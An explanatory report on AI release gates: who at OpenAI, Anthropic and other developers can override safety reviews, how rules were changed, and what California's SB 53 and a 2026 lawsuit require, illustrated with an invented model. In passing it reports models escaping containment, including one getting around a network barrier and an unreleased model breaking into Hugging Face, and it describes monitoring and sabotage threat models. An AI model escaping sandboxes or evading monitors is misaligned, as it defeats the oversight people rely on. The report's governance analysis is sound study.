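# Who may override safety gates on AI model release: rules, evidence and emergency exceptions

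## What a release gate is and what counts as overriding it

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before releasing them more widely. A release gate is a check that a model must pass before such a release, whether to the company's own employees or to the public. Developers usually describe their gates in a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous, what safeguards it will require if a model has them, and who decides. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published one. Nine of the twelve stated when they would halt deployment, and eight stated when they would halt development.

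Someone at each company can still release a model that has not passed its gate (a release override) or hold back one that has (a stop override). The question of who should hold such powers is older than AI. Auditors, for example, have long worried about senior staff who set controls aside.

### From training to release

Heron is an invented model whose developer is about to finish training it. The steps it goes through follow OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that company's safety framework, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer.

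Heron's first checks come before training ends. METR's template provides for light, often automated tests at each doubling of effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods), after each later phase of training, and before the developer gives new teams access to the model or gives it new tools. Even before these tests, a developer that expects its model to give non-experts real help with chemical or biological weapons must secure the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy.

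The full capability tests come next. They measure what a determined attacker could get out of Heron, so the testers use a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available. OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance, and adds slower "deep dives" such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies. Suppose Heron exceeds the warning score in biology. The reviewers then consider both the score and how sound the test was, and they treat the result as a lower bound because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model. They conclude from this capabilities report that Heron could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon, a level OpenAI calls "High."

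The next gate comes before a company uses the model internally. A model can do damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI's employees, for example, can give a model in internal use access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on an OpenAI policy post. That post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each advance. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also has a section on review before internal deployment. METR's template is stricter about a model that succeeds half the time on machine-learning projects that take an expert eight hours or more. Before employees may use such a model, the developer must make a safety case,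 a structured argument that the model will not sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in AI capabilities, and both a governance board and an outside organization should approve it.

This gate can miss problems it should catch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, in limited internal use, showed failures the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and later restored limited access. The pause is a plain example of a stop override, because the company withdrew a model that its earlier checks had let through.

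For public release, Heron's developer writes a second document, the safeguards report. Under OpenAI's rules, this report lists the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguards against each, with evidence that the safeguards work. It also estimates the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) and identifies any gaps in the information. The reviewers can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower launch. Their recommendation goes to the decision-maker, who at OpenAI is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

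Monitoring starts at launch. If it shows that the risk has become unacceptable, a developer that follows METR's template must restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Heron may also have to go through the gate again even if the model itself has not changed. If its developer decides to let customers retrain it or to publish its weights, the old reports may not cover the new conditions of use.

### Five acts that are easy to confuse

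Along this path, people at the company can do five things that look alike from outside, because in each case someone had doubts and Heron went ahead.

| Act | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting residual risk | The model meets the requirement, and the decision-maker accepts the risk that remains. | The reviewers find Heron's safeguards sufficient, note that a very skilled team might still defeat them, and the chief executive approves the launch. |
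| Waiver | Someone with authority gives written permission, in advance, to depart from one stated requirement. | A month before testing, the head of safety signs a memo that lets Heron's team replace an outside laboratory study with an internal one. |
| Release override | The decision-maker lets the model go ahead although it has not passed the gate. | The reviewers find that Heron's filters do not hold, and the chief executive launches on the planned date. |
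| Bypass | Someone proceeds without putting the matter to the gate at all. | A product team labels a much stronger Heron a minor update and ships it without telling the reviewers. |
| Rule change | The company rewrites the requirement so that the model passes. | After Heron crosses the biology threshold, the company raises the threshold and declares Heron to be below it. |

Accepting residual risk and overriding the gate can involve the same person and the same signature, but they differ in what the reviewers found. An override does not necessarily break the rules. Where reviewers only recommend, as at OpenAI, a chief executive who launches against their advice may be acting within the company's procedure, but the decision is still a release override. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so a chief executive who disagrees with the reviewers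 can say that the risk is small enough and call the override an acceptance of residual risk. A written finding dated before the decision makes that relabeling visible.

Unlike an override, a waiver covers one named requirement and is granted beforehand. If the head of safety signs a "waiver" after Heron has failed the test, that is an override. A developer does not need a waiver for lighter treatment that its rules already allow. METR's template allows a simpler assessment for a model that is no more capable than one with an established safety record, and any model that meets the written criteria qualifies. Similarly, OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To stay within its rules, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announce the adjustment and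 remain more protective than the competitor.

A bypass is harder to detect than an override because it leaves no decision to examine. It often involves a dispute over how a release is classified. OpenAI's rules cover any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a danger threshold if no existing safeguards report addresses the associated risks, and the reviewers decide doubtful cases. If the product team decided them instead, it could avoid the gate by labeling a deployment as outside the rules.

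Rule changes are the hardest of the five to judge, since companies have good reasons to revise young policies. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, in Free Press Journal, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, and that the company presented the work as part of a tightening of standards. Some rewriting was due, because the 2025 edition required the company to halt development of any model at the highest level, "Critical," until it had specified safeguards for that level. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to stop developing a potentially dangerous model in cases where a competitor had already released a similar one, citing competition and the lack of federal regulation. That loosened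 the policy, though the article does not connect the change to a particular model awaiting release. A change becomes suspect when a model has failed, or is about to fail, under the old rules and passes under the new ones.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time. On that reading, Anthropic would rarely need to override a release gate, since it could amend the policy first.

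### Wrong releases and wrong stops

Suppose the reviewers want two more months to repair Heron's filters, and the delay would cost the developer $1 billion. If it launches now, there is a probability *p* of a severe harm that the two months of work would have prevented. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If we assume a harm of $200 billion, launching now has an expected cost of *p* × $200 billion, while waiting costs $1 billion for certain. Waiting is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/200, or 0.5 percent, so even a reviewer who is 99 percent sure that launching now would cause no such harm should vote to wait.

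Most of the $200 billion loss would fall on outsiders. If lawsuits and lost customers cost the developer only $10 billion of that, waiting would save it money only when *p* was above 10 percent. When *p* is between 0.5 and 10 percent, a developer that counts only its own losses will launch when it ought to wait. The numbers are invented, and the argument fails if the extra two months would not reduce the danger. But the gap between the two thresholds is a reason to make release overrides harder to use than stop overrides, even if everyone acts in good faith.

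The recorded pauses have been expensive, and some have since been lifted. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a late phase of training, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter requirements brought substantial engineering work and significant costs and delays to research. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around a network barrier on September 20.

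A pause is not an override if the model has yet to meet the gate's requirements, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic's decision of November 2026 is less clear. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development. That would be a stop override for any model that had already met Anthropic's requirements.

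A wrong release is harder to take back. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, though it cannot undo what users have already done with it. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer switch the model off or recall the copies. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model indefinitely and retrain it to stop refusing requests. For this reason, METR's template rules out open weights for a model that has reached the template's chemical and biological danger tier. Internal use can also cause lasting harm, and Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats from it separately.

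The asymmetry weakens, and can reverse, when delay itself harms people. Attackers might already be exploiting flaws in hospital software that Heron can find and repair, or the version of Heron now in use might be giving dangerous medical advice while the corrected version waits for review. The harm to patients then counts against waiting. If it were equivalent to $20 billion, the threshold for *p* in the earlier calculation would rise from about 0.5 percent to just over 10 percent. An emergency override is a release override justified by harm that would occur before the gate process finished. This justification is narrower than the complaint that every delay keeps a useful product from someone, which applies to every gate and would justify abolishing them all. Speeding up the review, which does not override the gate, may also be enough. OpenAI has a fast track on which reviewers urgently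 process a report when a risk of severe harm develops quickly.

### Management override and the limits of the comparison

Management override is auditors' term for managers setting aside controls that otherwise work. The standard account comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a joint body of US accounting and auditing associations. Its premise is that even an organization with effective internal control may have a manager willing and able to override it.

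This makes override a different risk from weak control, with different remedies. If employees can pay false invoices because nobody compares them with orders, the company can add a comparison, but that does little against a finance director who can order the clerk to skip it. The person who runs a control, or who employs those who run it, can also defeat it. Similarly, a harder test of Heron's filters offers no protection from an executive who can launch regardless of the result. *Management Override*, a warning to public bodies from the Minnesota Office of the State Auditor, adds that a person may override controls without scheming, because they have a strong personality or "too many important things to do" to follow procedure. If nobody checks such a person, they can cancel out the other controls.

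COSO defines an override as departing from a control for an illegitimate purpose, either personal gain or making the organization's performance or compliance look better. Its examples include inflating revenue to reach a bonus target and issuing false sales invoices. COSO calls a departure for a legitimate reason "management intervention" and considers it necessary, because no procedure can anticipate every condition. Managers generally intervene openly and disclose it to the appropriate people, whereas those who override a control usually leave no record and mean to conceal it. A discussion of release gates needs a broader definition of override, because overriding a gate could fall into either category.

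The evidence on fraud therefore applies only in part, because fraud involves deceit. A finance director who invents a sale knows that it did not happen. An executive who releases Heron against advice may sincerely believe that the reviewers are too cautious, and may be right, since the tests are imperfect and applying the standard takes judgment. Research on fraud can show how rank gives people the means to defeat a control and keep others quiet about it, but not how often release decisions are mistaken. The usual remedies for fraud, detection and punishment, also do little for an honest misjudgment, which calls for better information and a second opinion from someone with less at stake in the launch. The comparison becomes close again when an executive hides a test result from the board or misdescribes it to the public, because the decision to release then involves deceit too, whatever the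 executive believes about the model.

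## What AI companies' published rules say about who can overrule a gate

Suppose Heron's reviewers find its filters too weak and advise against release. Whether anyone can release Heron anyway depends first on the developer's own rules. These rules are mostly voluntary and the developer can change them, but they state who has the power to decide.

### OpenAI's chief executive and the reviewers

Under Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders from several departments, reviews every deployment the framework covers. The group sends a recommendation with reasons to "OpenAI Leadership," meaning the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision.

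If Heron were OpenAI's model, the chief executive could launch it over the reviewers' objection, or without waiting for one. Appendix B lets Leadership decide without the reviewers' participation so that they cannot "filibuster," or block a decision by prolonging discussion. That purpose is reasonable, since reviewers who could deliberate forever would have a veto that the rules do not give them. But the clause applies even when the reviewers have not stalled, and it does not require Leadership to ask them afterwards what they would have advised. A chief executive who used it in ordinary circumstances would be complying with the rules, but the result would be very close to a bypass.

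The chief executive also chooses the reviewers. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and appoints the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to mix continuity with fresh perspectives. With such terms, a member who opposed Heron's launch could also lose their seat within a year without being dismissed.

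OpenAI says it will document the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, the company publishes the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact all of these. So if the chief executive released Heron against the group's advice, an employee who asked could probably find out. The public might not, because OpenAI does not promise to publish the group's recommendation.

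The board has authority over the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can see the process, review decisions and demand reports from Leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary." Appendix B does not require Leadership to tell the committee when it rejects the reviewers' advice, so a reversal depends on the directors learning of the disagreement. A reversal also comes after the decision, which would be too late if the model's weights had already been published.

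### The committee's power to halt a release

A second set of documents gives the committee more power than Appendix B does. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI was a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states had authority over the change. Both let it proceed on conditions. Delaware's issued a statement of no objection, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

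Under these agreements, the Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation and can require safety measures, up to and including halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This written stop override would let the committee hold Heron back even if the model passed every test and the chief executive approved the launch. The clause does not also let the committee release a model over the reviewers' objection, which fits the asymmetry between wrong releases and wrong stops.

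The agreements also allow the committee's chair to attend meetings of the company's board but not to be a member of it. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. This condition addresses the error in the earlier calculation, where a developer that counted only its own losses launched Heron when it should have waited. But the condition applies only to the directors, and Appendix B does not bring every launch before them. The chief executive's decision stands unless the committee learns enough in time to intervene.

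### OpenAI's newer rules and the missing rewrite

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the requirements of California's and the European Union's laws on advanced AI. In some respects it is stricter than the Preparedness Framework. It covers risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the older document's. It rules out deployment if the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards reduce it. OpenAI must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Anyone who later examined a disputed release could check whether those conditions had occurred.

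The new document still leaves the decision with the same person. The chief executive may not deploy a model with unacceptable risk, but also makes the final judgment about which risks to accept. The document refers to Appendix B for details of who governs deployment. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

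The two documents differ in how OpenAI can change them. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal department oversees revisions. Material revisions go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight." The company publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update, so a new rule could apply for most of a month before outsiders heard of it. For the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on any proposed change, and the chief executive decides, as in the ordinary procedure.

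OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, announced in August 2026, could change that procedure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thought the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The company was responding to Astra nearing the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and to a break-in during testing, when another unreleased model got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

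OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by mid-November. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It added that the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices."

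Meanwhile, OpenAI has been setting some of its rules by announcement. One requires monitoring software that samples every token (a word or word fragment) a model processes and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. According to Constantin, the rule applies to all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and adds about 20 percent to the computing needed. The rule is demanding, but OpenAI introduced it in a blog post and could withdraw it the same way. The 2025 edition leaves room for setting rules by announcement. It bans developing Critical models only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, and does not set out where the company must specify them or who must approve them.

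In its November account of its stage-by-stage safety reviews, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Foundation's committee, but Appendix B requires the group to review every deployment the framework covers. The word "may" could mean that the group now sees fewer decisions, or it could be loose drafting in a post for general readers. Until OpenAI clarifies this in a new edition, Appendix B is the better guide to who holds formal authority.

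ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will also give four outside organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to resources including model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, and that reports will follow. This could make a bad release easier to detect, but as ITPro describes the arrangement, the organizations evaluate models and safeguards and do not vote on releases.

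### Anthropic's two signatures and its Trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, July 8) gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee responsible for carrying out the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report on the dangers of the company's models and the safeguards against them. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the report. The chief executive and the officer receive the report with this criticism and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

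This is a second signature, a rule that two people or bodies must approve a decision. Its value depends on whether the second person can refuse. The policy does not state who appoints the officer, whether the chief executive can dismiss them, or what happens if the two disagree. The same officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports of violations. Anthropic has limited the problem with this last role. Staff can report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and a complaint about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one board member.

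Anthropic does not publish a new Risk Report with every release, so Heron might launch between two of them. If Heron were significantly more capable than any model whose risks Anthropic had already analyzed in public, the company would have to publish a separate analysis at launch. If a model in internal use brings a comparable jump in risk, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that it has. The next Risk Report must then explain how Anthropic decided to use the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable, which means the company reviews its own decision after the fact.

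Ordinarily, the chief executive and the officer can approve a Risk Report without the consent of Anthropic's board of directors or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they inform both promptly afterward. The Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

Both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. This is the argument that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The extra approval makes sense because every company can make the same argument about its competitors, and together they could use it to justify almost any release. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a "major" role. Anthropic's own staff write the report, and the chief executive and the officer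 approve it first.

Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must comply. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers, while the board is only consulted. A reviewing organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who do the work must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed. They may publish any criticism, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential details.

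Unless the Trust requests one, an external review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that matters for judging the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, calls "highly capable" a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust and have 30 days to comment. The board and the Trust usually receive it after the executives have approved it, so Heron could be in public use before the reviewers had finished. Anthropic intends to work toward completing the review earlier.

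OpenAI's committee can therefore stop Heron even if the chief executive wants to release it, while the Trust, unless the marginal-risk rule applies, can only arrange for independent experts to criticize the decision in public. The threat of criticism may deter a careless launch, but it will do less to stop an executive who sincerely believes the critics are wrong.

### Two changes to Anthropic's rules

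Written rules about who can overrule a gate matter less if the company can change the gate itself. Critics have objected to two of Anthropic's revisions for this reason.

The first took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Under that standard's rules on the theft of model weights, the only insiders Anthropic did not have to guard against had been highly sophisticated employees controlled by a foreign state. The revision excluded all "sophisticated insiders" and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic (2026) describes the change in its version history as a minor revision to a footnote.

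Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to make biological or chemical weapons. They were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats all of a model's refusals, than through theft. Relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights, so leaving those employees out changed the risk little. Anthropic's concern at a separate threshold, for models that automate AI research, was sabotage by the model itself, which does not require theft.

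Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. He also questioned whether the change was minor, since outsiders did not know how many employees had access to the systems that handle the weights. Anyone who stole the weights and posted them online would give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, which is the outcome ASL-3 was meant to prevent. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on there being few insiders capable of stealing the weights, or a low chance that one of them would, and the changelog gives no figures for either.

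The timing looks bad, but it does not show whether Anthropic changed the rule in order to pass. To judge that, we would need to know whether its security already met the old standard in the week before the launch. An honest reconsideration could have looked the same from outside, because a company is most likely to notice that part of a standard is excessive when it prepares to apply it for the first time. The suspicion would have been much weaker if Anthropic had announced the change months earlier, or had asked an outside body to confirm that it could also meet the old standard.

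The second revision, version 3.0 of February 2026, was much larger and dropped Anthropic's commitment that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Besides competition and federal inaction, Anthropic (2026) cited problems with the old policy itself. The company's tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not confidently claim that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A company acting alone might also be unable to build some of the safeguards that later models would require. Anthropic cited a finding by RAND, a research institute, that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible." The company could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of complying,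 but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic argued that if it stopped to build safeguards while competitors went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument assumes that a pause would not lead others to pause too, and that the research Anthropic could do by staying at the frontier outweighs the risk its own models add. Neither assumption is obviously wrong, but both are convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models.

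Version 3.4 replaces the general pledge with narrower promises to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the danger under control, it will also delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. In other cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing and remains free to do so.

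These promises place the burden of proof differently from OpenAI's clause on competitors. OpenAI must confirm what a rival has done before it relaxes its own safeguards, so those safeguards stay in place if the facts are unclear. Anthropic has a duty to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack the information it needs to tell. Because AI developers are secretive, the facts are usually unclear. OpenAI's rule is therefore more cautious on this point, although its chief executive has the final say on whether the facts have been confirmed.

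The blogger thezvi's complaint that Anthropic's policy has become a plan the company can alter at will is partly right. Any change must be proposed by the chief executive and the officer and approved by the board, which must consult the Trust. Anthropic must also publish the new version by the day it takes effect. These requirements are stricter than OpenAI's for changing its Preparedness Framework, but Anthropic still revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026. Some revisions strengthened outside control, such as the one that gave the Trust its powers over external review. Others reduced scrutiny. The July version guarantees access to the unredacted Risk Report for at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with ordinary clearance could read it. Anthropic attributed this change to the sensitivity of some of the material and the company's growth.

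The July version also changed the definition of "highly capable." Anthropic would not treat the pace test as met if AI tools were doing so much of the research that progress would be far slower without them, but the overall pace had stayed constant. The company argues that the threshold should mark the start of a dramatic acceleration, which a constant pace does not show. Even a well-argued change to the definition affects who can hold up a release, because the compulsory external review and the promises to delay depend on it.

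### Five other developers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* give less detail about authority. The table describes their 2025 editions, which the companies may have revised since.

| Company | Who reviews | Who decides | Oversight of the decision | What the company discloses |
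|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils on safety and responsibility | A corporate governance body, which must find the safety case adequate before general release | Periodic review of the framework's use by an internal council | Aims to inform governments if a model poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend for or against deployment | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Internal audit and the board | Capabilities, evaluations and risk classification |
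| Meta | Research and product teams, with expert advice | Senior leaders, who can approve, ask for more tests or require more safeguards | None specified | Information in model documentation and research papers |
| Amazon | The evaluation team, which reports dangerous results to senior executives | Senior leadership, in a go/no-go decision | None specified | Safety evaluations, in documentation published at launch |
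| xAI | A "risk owner" for each major risk | No final decision-maker named | None specified | Benchmark results at major releases |

At Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, as at OpenAI, executives of the company that wants to sell the model decide whether to release it. Microsoft usefully requires its executive officers to judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do, as well as whether to accept the recommendation. Google DeepMind gives the decision to a body instead of an individual, which makes it harder for one determined person to push a release through. This helps little if all the body's members report to that person, which Google DeepMind's framework does not rule out.

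None of the five sets out a procedure for reversing a release decision, and none is as clear as OpenAI about who appoints the reviewers. This clarity makes OpenAI look worse than it may be. Appendix B shows that the chief executive both chooses the reviewers and may disregard them, but the same could be true at a company whose rules mention only "senior leadership."

### Where practice can differ from the text

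A published framework is good evidence of who has formal authority, and it gives employees and journalists definite rules to hold the company to. But it doesn't show how often the chief executive rejects recommendations. Outsiders usually learn how a company applies its rules only if the company tells them or something goes wrong.

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most. It also extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that the three-month interval led to rushed work. The lapses were small and the explanation is plausible, but someone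 who read only the 2023 policy would have assumed that the company was meeting every requirement.

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a more serious gap, because nobody needs to override a safeguard that the company has not switched on. OpenAI had a framework, reviewers and monitoring tools, but according to Constantin it was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

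OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists the company's Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it, but whether the preparedness team still exists is disputed. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework shows that the post existed on paper in May 2026, but not how many people worked under it by August.

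In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, a year after Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had signed the memorandum with the company. ITPro reports that Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control." He also accused OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal records of its release decisions, which none of the seven companies' frameworks requires it to publish in full.

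## What the law requires when a company departs from its own gate

Suppose Heron's developer has published a framework that prohibits release until reviewers find the model's safeguards sufficient. The reviewers find them insufficient, but the chief executive launches Heron anyway in December 2026. A few years ago the company would only have broken a promise, but California and the European Union now make parts of that promise legally binding, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Under most of these laws, it is unclear how the authorities would learn that the company had departed from its framework.

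### California's duty to follow the framework

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and "comply with" it. The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, which is roughly the same threshold as in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

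Launching Heron would therefore be unlawful, because the company's own framework ruled it out. The launch might comply with both the framework and SB 53 if the framework let the chief executive reject the reviewers' advice. OpenAI's framework allows this, although the board may reverse the chief executive's decision. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it reviews safeguards before a release, but it does not set a standard for the safeguards or prohibit anyone from overruling the reviewers.

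At launch, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements. It does not have to disclose who made the decision or that the reviewers objected. But if the company praised Heron's filters in the summary and left out the finding against them, it could break another rule, which bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. An executive who sincerely thought the reviewers were wrong might use that exemption to defend a claim that Heron was safe, but would find it much harder to defend a claim that the company had followed its procedure.

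The duty to report incidents would probably not reveal the override. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The term covers death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. It does not cover a decision to release a model. In Heron's case, the office might receive no report until someone had been hurt.

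The company could also try changing its framework first. SB 53, like OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, allows 30 days to publish a material change, so the company could rewrite the rule and launch Heron before publishing the new text. The attorney general could argue that the old text bound the company until the new one was published, but the statute does not settle this.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, waiting two months to repair Heron's filters would have cost the developer $1 billion, equal to the maximum penalty for a thousand violations. A bill analysis from the California Legislature shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. A California State Assembly committee analyzed an earlier draft that would also have required annual outside audits from 2030.

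Without an audit, the state is most likely to learn about the override from an employee. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of Heron's reviewers had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law, or that it posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, she could tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The provision does not protect disclosures to a newspaper. If she then lost her job and showed that her report had contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

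Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer accused in it, so a complaint about the chief executive could reach the board without going through the chief executive. The late amendments removed contractors from the protections, which is a significant gap if outside testers do part of the work at a gate. The protections also don't cover Heron's product engineers, although California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation.

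### California's suit against OpenAI

California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI comes close to a test of these duties, but it concerns model testing and relies on older laws. The cover page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. Unfair competition law covers unlawful as well as deceptive business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

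The older laws allow stronger remedies than SB 53, which provides only a civil penalty for breaking a framework. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. In Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. He adds that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could prevent that.

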